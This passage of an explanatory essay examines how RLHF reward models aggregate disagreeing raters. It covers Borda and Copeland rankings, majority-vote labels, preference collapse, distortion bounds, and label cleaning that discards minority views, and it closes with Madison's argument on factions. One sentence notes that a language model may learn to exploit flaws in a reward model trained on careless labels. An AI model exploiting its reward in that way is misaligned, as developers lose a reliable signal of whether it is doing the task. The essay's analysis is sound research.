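Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the scores $r^*$ that minimise the expected logistic loss, a small change to any one score must leave the loss unchanged to first order. Differentiating with respect to $r(y)$ and setting the result to zero gives

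$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[\sigma(r^*(y) - r^*(z))\big] = B(y).$$

The left side is the average win rate that the reward model predicts for $y$, so the fitted model matches every response's average win rate, even if it mispredicts particular pairs. The function $f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}[\sigma(t - r^*(z))]$ rises with $t$, and $B(y) = f(r^*(y))$ for every response, so a response with a higher Borda score always has a higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace the first equation back through Bradley and Terry to the mathematician Zermelo. All three assumed that the votes followed the model, but the ranking result doesn't need that assumption.

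The method's use of Borda scores matters only when raters want different things. If every rater follows the same Bradley–Terry model, a response with a higher true reward is more likely to beat any given alternative, so it also has a higher Borda score.

Suppose the question about the ageing parent and the care home now has three possible answers. One puts the parent's wishes first, one balances the parent's needs against the asker's, and one puts the asker's own life first. Sixty per cent of raters rank them in that order. The other 40% like the balanced answer best and the parent-first answer least. To isolate the effect of values, assume no rater makes mistakes.

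| Answer | Votes against each rival | Borda score | Rivals beaten by majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent first | 60% against balanced, 60% against own life first | 0.60 | 2 |
| Balanced | 40% against parent first, 100% against own life first | 0.70 | 1 |
| Own life first | 40% against parent first, 0% against balanced | 0.20 | 0 |

A clear majority prefers the parent-first answer to either rival, but the balanced answer has the higher Borda score because every rater prefers it to the third answer. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to these shares gives the balanced answer a reward 0.31 higher than the parent-first answer. The reward model therefore predicts that 58% of raters prefer the balanced answer to the parent-first one, when only 40% do. Adding raters or choosing better ones would not correct this prediction, because the model already has unlimited data and the raters make no mistakes.

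Raters could change this result by lying. Suppose the 60% claimed to prefer the own-life-first answer to the balanced one. The balanced answer's Borda score would fall to 0.40, and the parent-first answer would win with 0.60. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive to misreport, which voting theorists have long associated with rules like Borda's. Isolated raters may not know enough about one another's preferences to act on it, but an organised group might.

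### Taking majority votes first

Developers who keep only the majority's choice on each pair can end up with a different winner. The Borda theorem still applies, but to these majority labels. Each probability $P(y \succ z)$ becomes 1 or 0, so a response's average win rate is the proportion of its rivals that it beats in a majority vote. If responses are sampled equally, ranking them by this proportion is the Copeland rule from voting theory. In the care home example, the parent-first answer comes first because it beats both rivals.

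The labels now contain no disagreement, so an unrestricted fit would push the leads towards infinity, as happens with raters who never make mistakes. A small penalty on large scores prevents this without changing the order.

Two developers could therefore hire the same raters, show them the same pairs and train rewards that favour different answers. A reward fitted to all the individual votes favours the balanced answer, while one fitted to the majority's choice on each pair favours the parent-first answer. A larger pool makes each result more certain but doesn't reduce the difference between them. When the developer takes the majority's choice first, Condorcet's theorem applies to each pair separately.

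When raters disagree, majority preferences can form a cycle that no set of scores can reproduce. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, give Condorcet's example. One third of people rank three responses in the order 1, 2, 3, another third in the order 2, 3, 1, and the rest in the order 3, 1, 2. Two thirds then prefer 1 to 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1. All three responses have the same Borda score, so Bradley–Terry learning gives them equal rewards and predicts an even split on every pair, even though two thirds of people agree on each one. Xiao and colleagues also cite a result that, with only three raters, a cycle becomes nearly certain as the number of responses grows.

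### The choice of alternatives

A response's Borda score depends on which responses it is compared with, and the developer determines those, not the raters. In the care home example, let $d$ be the share of candidates that are own-life-first answers. If a comparison between two copies of the same answer counts as a tie, the balanced answer's Borda score minus the parent-first answer's is $0.4d - 0.1(1-d)$, which is positive when $d$ is more than one fifth. The parent-first answer therefore wins if the developer's language model writes own-life-first answers 10% of the time, but the balanced answer wins if it writes them 30% of the time. This change can happen even with unlimited raters whose preferences stay the same.

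Language models are especially prone to this, according to Halpern and colleagues, because a model asked for many responses tends to produce the same few answers in different words. Each paraphrase counts as a separate candidate in the comparisons, so an answer that the model repeats often can change the ranking of the others. Developers can merge exact copies, but near-copies are harder to deal with.

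*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a small change in how often one response is sampled reverses the learned ranking of two others. The example has two equally large groups and three responses. The first group's rewards are 6, 1 and 4, and the second group's are 3, 9 and 4, so the second response has the highest average reward, at 5. With the first two responses sampled equally often, the learned ranking puts the second above the first when the third makes up 2% of the candidates, but below it when the third makes up 4%. Such a small change is enough because the vote between the first two is nearly tied.

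To see whether this happens with real opinions, Shirali and colleagues took 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They treated the answers to each question as competing responses and estimated how much different groups valued each one. For 306 questions, about 20%, they could change the Borda ranking by changing how often each answer was sampled, and for 136 of these the top answer changed too. In half of the 306 cases, shifting less than 23% of the sampling from some answers to others was enough.

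One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. Borda's rule, with all four answers sampled equally, chose an answer that every political group ranked second or third. A different answer, the Republicans' first choice, had the highest average reward. These are survey answers rather than chatbot responses, and the estimated rewards depend on an assumed model of choice. Still, in this data, the answers to four questions in five kept the same ranking however the researchers sampled them.

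### A mild majority against an appalled minority

Votes also lose information about how much people care. Shirali and colleagues describe a population in which 90% slightly prefer a response that the other 10% find offensive. Both groups give the safe response a reward of 0.5, but the majority gives the offensive one a reward of 1 and the minority gives it −10.

The average reward is 0.5 for the safe response and $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-10) = -0.1$ for the offensive one, so the safe response is ahead by 0.6. But if each group follows its own Bradley–Terry model, a random rater chooses the offensive response with probability

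$$0.9\,\sigma(0.5) + 0.1\,\sigma(-10.5) \approx 0.56.$$

The reward model therefore learns that the offensive response leads by 0.24. Condorcet's formula then shows what happens when a developer takes a majority vote and enlarges the pool:

| Number of raters | Probability that the vote picks the offensive response |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 |
| 101 | 0.89 |
| 1,001 | above 0.999 |

If the better response is the one with the higher average reward, a single rater chooses it 44% of the time, and a majority vote of a thousand raters almost never does.

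The vote and the average reward can favour different responses because choice probabilities level off as the difference in reward grows. A member of the minority already chooses the offensive response only about once in 36,000 times, so that person's votes would look the same if the response were ten times as hurtful. The safe response has the higher average reward whenever the minority exceeds about 4.5% of the population, but it is expected to win the vote only when the minority exceeds about 20%. Between these two figures, enlarging the pool makes the response with the lower average reward more likely to win.

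The minority would do even worse if the majority were more consistent. Members of the majority care so little that they choose the offensive response only 62% of the time, and this near-randomness keeps the vote close. If they always followed their slight preference, the offensive response would get 90% of the votes. In this one respect, inconsistent choices are informative, because people choose more randomly when they have less at stake.

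Shirali and colleagues defend averaging rewards against the objection that it sets one person's distress against another's mild enjoyment. Adding a constant to all of one group's rewards leaves that group's choices unchanged, so we can't tell the original rewards from the shifted ones using choice data. A sensible way of combining rewards should therefore rank the responses in the same order before and after the shift. Averaging does, but the rule of choosing the response whose worst-off group does best does not. That rule selects the safe response at first, but selects the offensive one if we add 20 to both of the minority's rewards. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of the groups' rewards meet this requirement, and they see equal weight per person as the natural choice.

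The argument rules out some ways of aggregating preferences but does not settle which one to use. In a Bradley–Terry model, the size of a reward difference measures how consistently someone chooses, so a calm rater who always chooses the same way on a point of grammar would register as strong a preference as someone deeply hurt by a response. Shirali and colleagues say that the choice of aggregation is ultimately a social and policy question, and that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight. Whether or not the average is the right goal, anonymous comparisons are not enough to learn it.

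### How much average utility can the method lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how far a method can fall short of the best achievable average utility in the worst case. In their model, each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(x) - u(y)))$. A larger $\beta$ means people choose more decisively. With $\beta = 5$, someone whose utilities for two responses are 1 and 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time.

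A method's distortion is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility the method achieves, measured for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 3 means the method may achieve only a third of what was possible. Gölz and colleagues define distortion in the limit of infinitely many users, so it excludes random error from a small pool, and recruiting more people can't reduce it.

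We can find the size of the problem by pushing the 90–10 case to its extreme. Let a small minority $m$ have utilities of 1 for the first response and 0 for the second. Everyone else has 0 for the first and a tiny utility $\varepsilon$ for the second, and so chooses the second with probability of about $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{\beta\varepsilon}{4}$. The vote is tied when

$$(1-m)\,\frac{\beta\varepsilon}{4} = m\Big(\frac12 - \sigma(-\beta)\Big),$$

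and the slightest increase in $\varepsilon$ hands victory to the second response. The average utilities are $m$ for the first response and $(1-m)\varepsilon$ for the second. Their ratio at the tie is

$$\frac{m}{(1-m)\varepsilon} = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

For $\beta = 5$ this is about 2.5, so a majority vote may deliver only 40% of the achievable average.

Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a better ratio than this if each user makes only one comparison. The general reason is that different populations can produce the same comparisons, so even infinite data of this kind can't identify the population. If each user makes several comparisons, the bound still applies to RLHF and many other methods, but not to all possible methods.

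Some methods do worse than the minimum. Gölz and colleagues compare RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mixture of responses that no other mixture would beat in a vote, rather than giving each response a score. The table gives their bounds for large $\beta$, first when training may move the language model any distance from its starting point and then when training must keep it close.

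| Method | Distortion without a limit on drift | Distortion with a limit on drift |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | between about $\beta$ and the order of $\beta^2$ | grows at least exponentially in $\beta$, and has no upper bound under some ways of choosing pairs |
| Nash learning | about $\beta/2$ | about $\beta/2$ |
| Any method, with one comparison per user | at least about $\beta/2$ | at least about $\beta/2$ |

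The bounds in the right-hand column matter more in practice, because developers normally limit drift. The left-hand column applies directly to public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which rank AI models by fitting a single Bradley–Terry model to many users' votes on different kinds of task.

These are worst cases, and a real population may be far from them. The ratio also depends on what counts as zero utility for each person, which their choices don't reveal. In Shirali and colleagues' 90–10 case, if each person gets zero utility from the response they like less, the safe response has 2.3 times the average utility of the offensive one, compared with a worst-case ratio of 5.25 for people this decisive. If we rescale everyone's rewards so that the lowest, −10, becomes 0 and the highest, 1, stays at 1, the averages are 0.95 and 0.90, a ratio of 1.06. The offensive response wins the vote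 either way. Distortion bounds therefore show that a large pool doesn't guarantee good average utility, but they don't estimate how much users of any real chatbot have lost.

### The case for the standard method

Despite its worst cases, Borda's rule has the advantage of favouring broadly acceptable responses over those that one side loves and the other detests, as Halpern and colleagues explain. In the care home example, no rater ranked the balanced answer last, whereas 40% ranked the parent-first answer last. The compromise might be a reasonable choice for a chatbot that must give everyone the same answer, even if a majority would prefer something else.

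Critics reply that the same tendency rewards blandness. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, one third of people strongly prefer long summaries, one third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average reward, 1 versus 1.33 for the other two, but they win 50.3% of comparisons with each, so Borda's rule ranks them first. Whether they are a good compromise or just a bland one depends on how much people dislike them, which the votes record poorly. A compromise can also win only if the language model has written one. In the 90–10 case, raters saw only two responses, so Borda's rule reduced to a majority vote and gave the minority no protection.

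Xiao and colleagues defend RLHF on different grounds. They ask why it works well in practice when theorists have shown that it violates basic principles of voting. One of these is Condorcet consistency, which requires that a response preferred by a majority to every rival come first. The parent-first answer is such a response, but the Borda ranking puts it second. Xiao and colleagues observe that in many datasets no more than one rater labels each pair, so every pair has a clear winner, as it would after a majority vote. They prove that RLHF then gives the highest score to any response that beats all of its rivals. If several raters label each pair, training on the majority's choice achieves the same result through the Copeland rule.

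The proof is sound, but with one rater per pair, the "majority" in it is just that rater's vote. Suppose a different random rater judges each of the three pairs in the care home example. The parent-first answer beats both rivals with probability $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$, the balanced answer beats both with probability 0.40, and the labels form a cycle with probability 0.24. RLHF will reward the winner in these labels, which is more often the balanced answer than the parent-first answer that most people prefer.

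Spreading more raters over more pairs wouldn't necessarily fix this, because reward models learn from similar pairs on different prompts. If a model can't distinguish between a thousand such pairs, it will fit the 60–40 split across all of them and produce the Borda ranking again. For a developer who has decided that the majority should prevail, it is more dependable to have many raters judge each pair and keep the majority's choice. This is one of the few clear uses for a larger pool when values differ. Xiao and colleagues also propose a criterion of fairness between subgroups, group preference matching, and find that RLHF fails it.

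## Is a minority's preference diluted, or treated as error?

Both happen, at different stages of training. A developer who fits the reward to every rater's judgement dilutes the minority's preference, but the minority's votes still reduce the winning answer's lead. A developer who keeps only the majority's choice on each pair, or removes raters who disagree with the rest, treats the minority's votes as errors. Users may notice little difference, because the last stage of training can make the model almost certain to give the winning answer even when its lead in reward is small.

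In the business-plan example, 70% of raters want blunt criticism and 30% want encouragement. Raters make mistakes in one judgement out of five, so they choose the blunt answer 62% of the time and the encouraging one 38% of the time.

### What the reward model keeps

From this split, the reward model learns a lead of $\ln(0.62/0.38) = 0.49$ for the blunt answer. If all the raters had wanted blunt criticism and made mistakes at the same rate, 80% of judgements would have favoured it and the lead would have been 1.39. The minority has therefore cut the lead by about two thirds but hasn't changed the order, and it can't when there are only two answers and both groups are equally careful. With more answers, a minority's votes can also help decide which comes first, as they did for the balanced answer about the care home.

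Under the Bradley–Terry model, a small lead means that two answers are close in quality, but here no rater thinks they are close. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that current training treats such disagreement as noise, and that an averaged reward can't distinguish pairs on which all raters agree from pairs on which they split evenly. The second claim goes too far, since agreement produces a large lead and an even split produces none. However, an averaged reward can't distinguish an even split between people with strong views from a pool of people who don't care either way.

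Asking raters how strongly they prefer an answer doesn't solve this. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways developers use such graded ratings. One is to replace each vote with a target probability, for example 0.95 if the rater finds the chosen answer "significantly better" and 0.65 if only "negligibly better". If the 62% and the 38% both call their choice significantly better, the average target for the blunt answer is $0.62 \times 0.95 + 0.38 \times 0.05 = 0.61$, a lead of 0.44. If every rater had found the blunt answer negligibly better, the target would have been 0.65 and the lead 0.62. Averaging discards the raters' disagreement, so an answer that everyone mildly prefers gets a larger lead than one that most people strongly prefer and many strongly reject.

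### From 62% of the votes to 99% of the answers

Training the language model on this reward, with a drift penalty of strength $\tau$, ideally multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor proportional to $\exp(r/\tau)$. Because the lead is the logarithm of the raters' odds, the odds of the model giving the blunt answer become

$$\frac{\pi(\text{blunt})}{\pi(\text{encouraging})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{blunt})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{encouraging})} \times \left(\frac{0.62}{0.38}\right)^{1/\tau}.$$

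Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive the same rule for any split of opinion. They put the usual penalty weight between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the raters' odds to somewhere between the 10th and the 100th power. If the starting model gives both answers equally often, the trained model gives the favoured answer this often:

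| Judgements for and against the favoured answer | Penalty weight 1 | Penalty weight 0.5 | Penalty weight 0.1 | Penalty weight 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51–49 | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 55–45 | 55% | 60% | 88% | above 99.9% |
| 62–38 | 62% | 73% | 99.3% | above 99.9% |
| 70–30 | 70% | 84% | 99.98% | above 99.9% |

With a weight of 1, the outputs keep the raters' split, but with a weight of 0.1, users get the encouraging answer only 0.7% of the time. More careful raters would make things worse for the minority. If nobody made mistakes, the split would be 70–30 and the encouraging answer's share would fall to 0.02%.

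Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme form of this, in which the trained model virtually disregards the minority's preferences. They report that with a penalty weight of 0.1, a preference above 70% in the reward model becomes more than 99% in the outputs. By the formula above, 61.3% is enough to reach 99%.

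But their main concern is the starting model. Suppose nine out of ten of its answers are encouraging. With a penalty weight of 1, the trained model gives the blunt answer only 15% of the time, although 62% of judgements favour it. With a weight of 0.1, that rises to 94%. If the starting model never gives one of the answers, no finite reward will make the trained model give it. Collapse in this sense can eliminate the view that most raters hold, even if the reward model is perfect.

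Xiao and colleagues drew two responses to each prompt from real starting models. One response was often far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because each added word lowers a text's probability. This makes it hard to say how often opinions collapse this way. A particular long, encouraging answer may be much less probable than a particular short, blunt one, yet the model may still produce encouraging answers as often as blunt ones when all possible wordings are counted.

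The penalty's effect on minorities therefore depends on where the model starts. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, imagine a company that recruits raters in both San Francisco and Tokyo, finds that their labels conflict, and strengthens the penalty to cope with the noise. They expect this to pull the model back towards the majority, which it would do if the starting model already leaned that way. If the starting model favoured neither side, a stronger penalty would keep the outputs closer to the raters' split, and removing the penalty would lead the model to produce only what the majority prefers.

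Developers can also use a reward model without further training the language model, by drawing several answers to a prompt and returning the one with the highest score. This method is called best-of-$N$. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses it alongside policy training, since both shift a model's outputs towards high-scoring answers. If blunt and encouraging answers are equally common and every blunt one scores higher, the user sees encouragement only when all $N$ draws are encouraging. With seven draws this happens once in 128 times, about as often as with a penalty weight of 0.1. The size of the score gap makes no difference, so users see encouragement equally rarely whether 5% or 49% of raters prefer it.

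### Should the outputs match the votes?

This sharpening is welcome if the 38% were mistakes. Suppose the raters had been checking which of two answers gives the right dose of a medicine. A model that gave the wrong dose 38% of the time would be dangerous, and one that did so 0.7% of the time would be much better than a typical rater. Slocum and colleagues concede that where preferences vary because of random error, favouring the majority reduces the error in the result, much as a majority vote does.

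When the variation is real, both research groups propose changing the penalty. Xiao and colleagues replace it with a term that rewards variety, which in theory makes the outputs match the reward model's split exactly. Their first version made one small model write gibberish, because it spread probability over the vast number of meaningless texts. A second version applied the new term only to texts to which the starting model gave a reasonably high probability. This reduced the mismatch between outputs and reward model by 29% in one language model and by 41% in another. Slocum and colleagues keep the penalty but let the developer control variety separately. Their method can reproduce the raters' split in theory, but they got the best results from settings between that and standard training, because too much variety lowered quality.

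Yet a model whose outputs match the votes may not serve the minority well. In the business-plan example, such a model would encourage 38% of users, chosen at random. If 70% of users want bluntness and 30% want encouragement, as the raters do, then $0.7 \times 0.62 + 0.3 \times 0.38$, or 55% of users, would get the kind of answer they want. The model that is nearly always blunt would satisfy 70%. Users who want encouragement would get it more often from the first model, but still only 38% of the time. Matching the votes makes more sense when one answer can mention several views, or when people ask the same question repeatedly to get ideas.

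A user can also ask for encouragement, so a one-sided default would do little harm as long as the model can still follow that request. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether models keep this ability after training. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or keep it flexible, where each option expresses one side of a cultural value. They trained models towards one side, then explicitly told them to answer from one side or the other.

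Before training, the model could follow both instructions on 88% of questions. After three passes through training data that always favoured one side, it could do so on 0.9%. Its success rate at identifying which option expressed which side also fell, from 76% to 11%. When the models wrote answers in their own words, their ability to take the other side lasted longer but eventually declined too.

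Dierking and colleagues repaired the loss in one of the models by giving it extra training on recognising which option matched which view. Both abilities rose above 90%, while its default stayed mostly the same. Their figures come from single training runs with entirely one-sided labels, which are more extreme than a 62–38 split. But they also found that a weaker penalty made models harder to steer, and a weak penalty turns a divided vote into a nearly one-sided target. A minority may therefore lose the default answer and then some of its ability to ask for another one.

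### Majority-vote labels

When developers keep only the majority's choice on each pair, as Halpern and colleagues say many prominent systems do, the minority's votes disappear before the reward model sees them. How many disappear depends on the number of raters per pair. For the business-plan example, Condorcet's formula gives these shares:

| Raters per pair | Labels that favour the encouraging answer | Lead of the blunt answer |
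|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 0.49 |
| 3 | 32% | 0.74 |
| 5 | 28% | 0.93 |
| 11 | 20% | 1.36 |
| 101 | under 1% | about 5 |

The last column assumes that the reward model learns from many such pairs and can't distinguish them, so it fits the overall share of labels. With 101 raters per pair, the vote has already widened the lead so much that even a penalty weight of 1 leaves the encouraging answer with under 1% of the outputs.

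This is one way that enlarging a pool directly harms a minority. If 100,000 judgements are spread over 100,000 different pairs, about 38,000 labels favour encouragement. If they are spread over about 1,000 pairs, with 101 raters each and a majority vote deciding each label, only six or seven do. If there were a shared truth, the same vote would have removed nearly all the wrong labels, and the resulting file doesn't show whether the vote removed errors or a minority's preference.

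A developer could keep the minority's votes in the data by storing the vote count with each pair and fitting the reward to it. That would restore the lead of 0.49, so the minority's preference would again be diluted. This requires no extra data collection, but it gives up the protection against careless votes that led developers to adopt majority labels.

### Why dissenters look like bad raters

Unlike a majority vote, Dawid and Skene's method weights raters by reliability, which it estimates from how well they agree with the consensus. Suppose every pair contains a blunt answer and an encouraging one, and enough people judge each pair for the consensus to favour bluntness nearly every time. If members of the majority agree with the consensus 80% of the time and members of the minority 20% of the time, the method estimates their competence at 0.8 and 0.2, even though both groups are equally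 careful.

The log-odds rule for weighting votes gives members of the majority a weight of 1.39 and members of the minority a weight of −1.39, so a minority rater's vote for encouragement counts as evidence for bluntness. This is sensible if the rater has misread the instructions and is pressing the wrong button, because reversing the votes recovers what the rater meant. But if the rater does want encouragement, it turns a sincere vote into support for the other side. With the minority's votes reversed, every rater in effect votes for bluntness with probability 0.8, and a weighted vote of five raters favours the blunt answer 94% of the time, compared with 72% for an unweighted majority vote.

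Real raters judge a mixture of pairs, which weakens the effect but extends it to more pairs. Suppose only one pair in ten concerns bluntness and the others have a correct answer, which every rater picks 80% of the time. A minority rater then agrees with the consensus on 74% of all pairs and a majority rater on 80%. The minority rater's weight is 1.05 instead of 1.39, a quarter less. This lower weight applies to every pair, including factual ones on which the minority rater is as accurate as anyone else.

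Simpler schemes weight raters in proportion to how often they agree with others. Sahoo and colleagues argue that this amplifies the majority, and that developers worsen the problem by recruiting people with similar backgrounds to get consistent labels. They offer no data for either claim, but the arithmetic supports the first. If 30% of raters are in the minority, and each has a weight of 0.2 while each majority rater has 0.8, the minority has about 10% of the total weight.

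The crudest method is to drop raters who agree too little with the consensus. In the version of the example where all pairs concern bluntness, this removes the whole minority. Agreement with the majority's answer rises from 62% to 80%, and so does the share of judgements in the dataset that the reward model can predict correctly. The majority answer's lead in reward rises from 0.49 to 1.39. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the encouraging answer's share of the outputs falls from 0.7% to about one in a million. A developer who looked only at agreement and accuracy would conclude that the dataset had improved.

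The improvement would have been real if the dropped 30% had been people clicking at random to get paid. Agreement would then have started at $0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.71$ and risen to the same 80%. But random clickers agree with the consensus 50% of the time, more often than the careful minority does, so a filter on agreement would drop the minority first and might keep the clickers. When the work also includes pairs with a correct answer, as above, this happens if more than half of the pairs concern bluntness. If fewer do, the clickers have the lower scores and the filter drops them first.

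### When cleaning removes opinions

Some methods filter individual labels instead of raters. In a recent example, *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) list inattention, lack of expertise, and "cognitive fatigue or subjective bias" among the reasons why human raters give inconsistent labels. They acknowledge that preference data rests on subjective evaluation, but they define a single true rating for each response, the same for everyone, and count any label that departs from it as noise.

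Their method places each prompt and response in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. It then matches the labels to the reward model's predictions for similar texts. A label that contradicts its neighbours is harder to match than one that fits them. The developer decides what fraction of the data to match, and the method leaves out the labels that are hardest to match. In a small artificial example, matching 60% of the data excluded all the labels that the researchers had corrupted.

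Such a filter would tend to exclude the minority's ratings of business-plan answers. Most raters marked encouraging answers down, so a high rating for one contradicts the ratings of similar answers, just as a misclick would. With 38% of the labels on the minority's side, a developer who kept 62% of all labels could lose nearly all of the minority's. Pan and colleagues describe the excluded labels as those that contradict the consensus, which is true of both mistakes and minority preferences.

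They also used an existing tool to estimate the noise in popular datasets. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in one safety dataset, 39% in HH-RLHF (which Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic), and 48% in SHP. If 48% of labels were errors in a choice between two options, the raters would have been right only 52% of the time, barely better than chance. Some of the flagged labels may well be errors, but others could reflect a real difference of opinion, or a judgement that depends on something the tool couldn't detect.

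A minority's preference and rater error can look alike in the data. Dierking and colleagues simulated a population divided 75–25 by flipping the labels on a random quarter of their training questions. Exactly the same procedure would simulate raters who are careless a quarter of the time. When each question has one label and no record of who gave it, a minority appears only as a percentage of labels that point the other way.

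Cleaning can still be useful. When raters choose between two pieces of code and a tired one picks the version that doesn't run, removing that label doesn't discard anyone's preference. Careless labels also do damage, because a reward model can memorise them, and the language model may then learn to exploit the resulting flaws. The case for cleaning is strongest when the rater would withdraw the label if someone pointed out the mistake, as the rater who chose the broken code would, unlike one who wanted encouragement.

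### Does size protect minorities?

James Madison argued in *Federalist No. 10* (1787) that minorities are safer in a large group than in a small one. The essay was part of a series urging Americans to adopt their new constitution. Critics feared that a republic covering all the states would be too big to govern itself. Madison replied that its size would help to control what he called factions.

Madison defines a faction as a group of citizens, whether a minority or a majority, united by a passion or interest that conflicts with the rights of others or with the lasting interests of the community. He considers two ways of removing the causes of faction. Abolishing liberty would, he thinks, be worse than faction itself. Giving all citizens the same opinions, passions and interests is, he thinks, impracticable, because people reason differently and own different kinds and amounts of property.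 So he turns to controlling the effects. A minority faction can be outvoted, but a majority faction can use the vote to oppress others. Preventing that requires either keeping a majority from sharing the same harmful motive at the same time, or keeping its members from acting on it together.

Madison argues that a majority of citizens is less likely to share a motive to harm the rest in a large republic: "Extend the sphere, and you take in a greater variety of parties and interests." If a majority does share such a motive, its size and the distance between its members make it harder for them to discover their own strength and act in unison.

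Madison's larger republic protects minorities by bringing in different people. Landowners in one state join merchants and manufacturers in others, and a religious sect that dominates one region meets rival sects elsewhere. Hiring more raters from the same population doesn't add this variety, so a pool of 10,000 protects minorities no better than a pool of 100. The raters who want encouragement grow from 30 to 3,000 but remain 30% of the pool. A larger sample also makes them less likely to win by chance. As the table above shows, they win a majority vote on a given pair 20% of the time with 11 raters, and less than 1% of the time with 101.

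Recruiting from a different population comes closer to what Madison had in mind. Suppose the developer doubles the pool with raters from a country where 80% want encouragement. Now 55% of the whole pool want encouragement and 45% want bluntness. Encouragement, originally the minority preference, wins, but the more varied pool still has an outvoted minority, the raters who want bluntness.

This is because a comparison between two answers nearly always has a majority side. Madison relied on many interests making different demands, so that no single one could command a majority. Raters can't make demands of their own and must choose one of the two answers in front of them, whatever they care about.

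Suppose that a fifth of raters want bluntness, a fifth want encouragement, and the other three fifths care about other things, such as length, sources or legal detail. If this last group chooses the blunt answer 60% of the time, the blunt answer gets 56% of all votes. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the trained model is then blunt 92% of the time. This result is as one-sided as if a majority had wanted bluntness, though only a fifth of raters did and just as many wanted encouragement.

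Having several answers compete at once wouldn't restore Madison's protection. If four kinds of answer have 30%, 25%, 25% and 20% support, and the reward model scores each by the logarithm of its support, then training with equal starting probabilities and a penalty weight of 0.1 raises these shares to the 10th power. The first kind then makes up about 75% of the outputs, whereas a party with 30% of the seats in a legislature would need allies.

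Madison's second protection, the difficulty of acting together, has no counterpart in reward learning. The raters in a majority don't need to discover their strength, trust one another or agree on a plan. Each judges a few pairs alone, perhaps without knowing that anyone disagrees, and the training loss adds up their votes. Making the pool larger or more dispersed doesn't make those votes harder to combine. Removing dissenting raters or labels goes further and comes close, within the data, to giving everybody the same opinions, a cure for faction that Madison thought impracticable.

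Part of his argument still holds. A reward depends on the prompt as well as the response, so different majorities can prevail on different subjects. Someone outvoted on business plans may be in the majority on recipes or bedtime stories. Suppose raters divide 70–30 on each of 20 subjects. If the same people are in the minority every time, 30% of raters lose on everything. If the divisions are unrelated, each person still loses on six subjects on average, but fewer than 2% lose on more than half. Variety spreads the losses without reducing their total, so few people find the model unsuitable for nearly everything they ask.

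How much this helps depends on how people's preferences are correlated. Gârbacea points out that someone in the minority on formality, detail and communication style gets a model that is wrong for them on all three. If 40% of people were in the minority on each, this would happen to 6.4% of people if the three preferences were unrelated, and to 40% if they always coincided. Preferences that come from the same culture or religion are more likely to coincide, so a cultural or religious minority would be outvoted repeatedly.

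The reward model must also distinguish between subjects. Suppose four fifths of the comparisons concern business plans, where 62% of judgements favour a blunt answer, and one fifth concern bereavement, where 62% favour a gentle one. A reward model that distinguishes the two will learn both majority preferences. One that learns a single preference for all prompts will favour bluntness everywhere, including in answers to bereaved people, because blunt answers win 57% of the comparisons overall.

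Language models carry values from one subject to another. When Dierking and colleagues left all questions about work and family out of the training data, the models' defaults on those questions still moved almost as strongly towards the trained side. But the training pushed the same way on every subject, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model would learn the preferences of two majorities that wanted opposite things on different subjects.

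## How much of the disagreement among real raters is error, and how much is value?

How much of the disagreement is error and how much is value depends on what raters are judging. Disagreements about length and format seem to be mostly differences in taste, though often mild ones. Raters disagree about harm both because they hold different standards and because individual raters often judge inconsistently.

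Some researchers attribute most disagreement among raters to carelessness, ambiguity and unclear instructions, so they expect a better-run project to have less of it. Plank (2022), in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, argues that labels often vary because people really disagree or because several answers are plausible, and that developers should keep this information.

### How often raters agree with each other, and with themselves

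Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets of chatbot responses, most of them to real users' requests. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. Leaving out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, raters preferred different responses on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Agreement between raters, measured by weighted kappa (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

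Agreement can be much higher than this. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 language model responses, and the average correlation between two people's ratings was 0.97.

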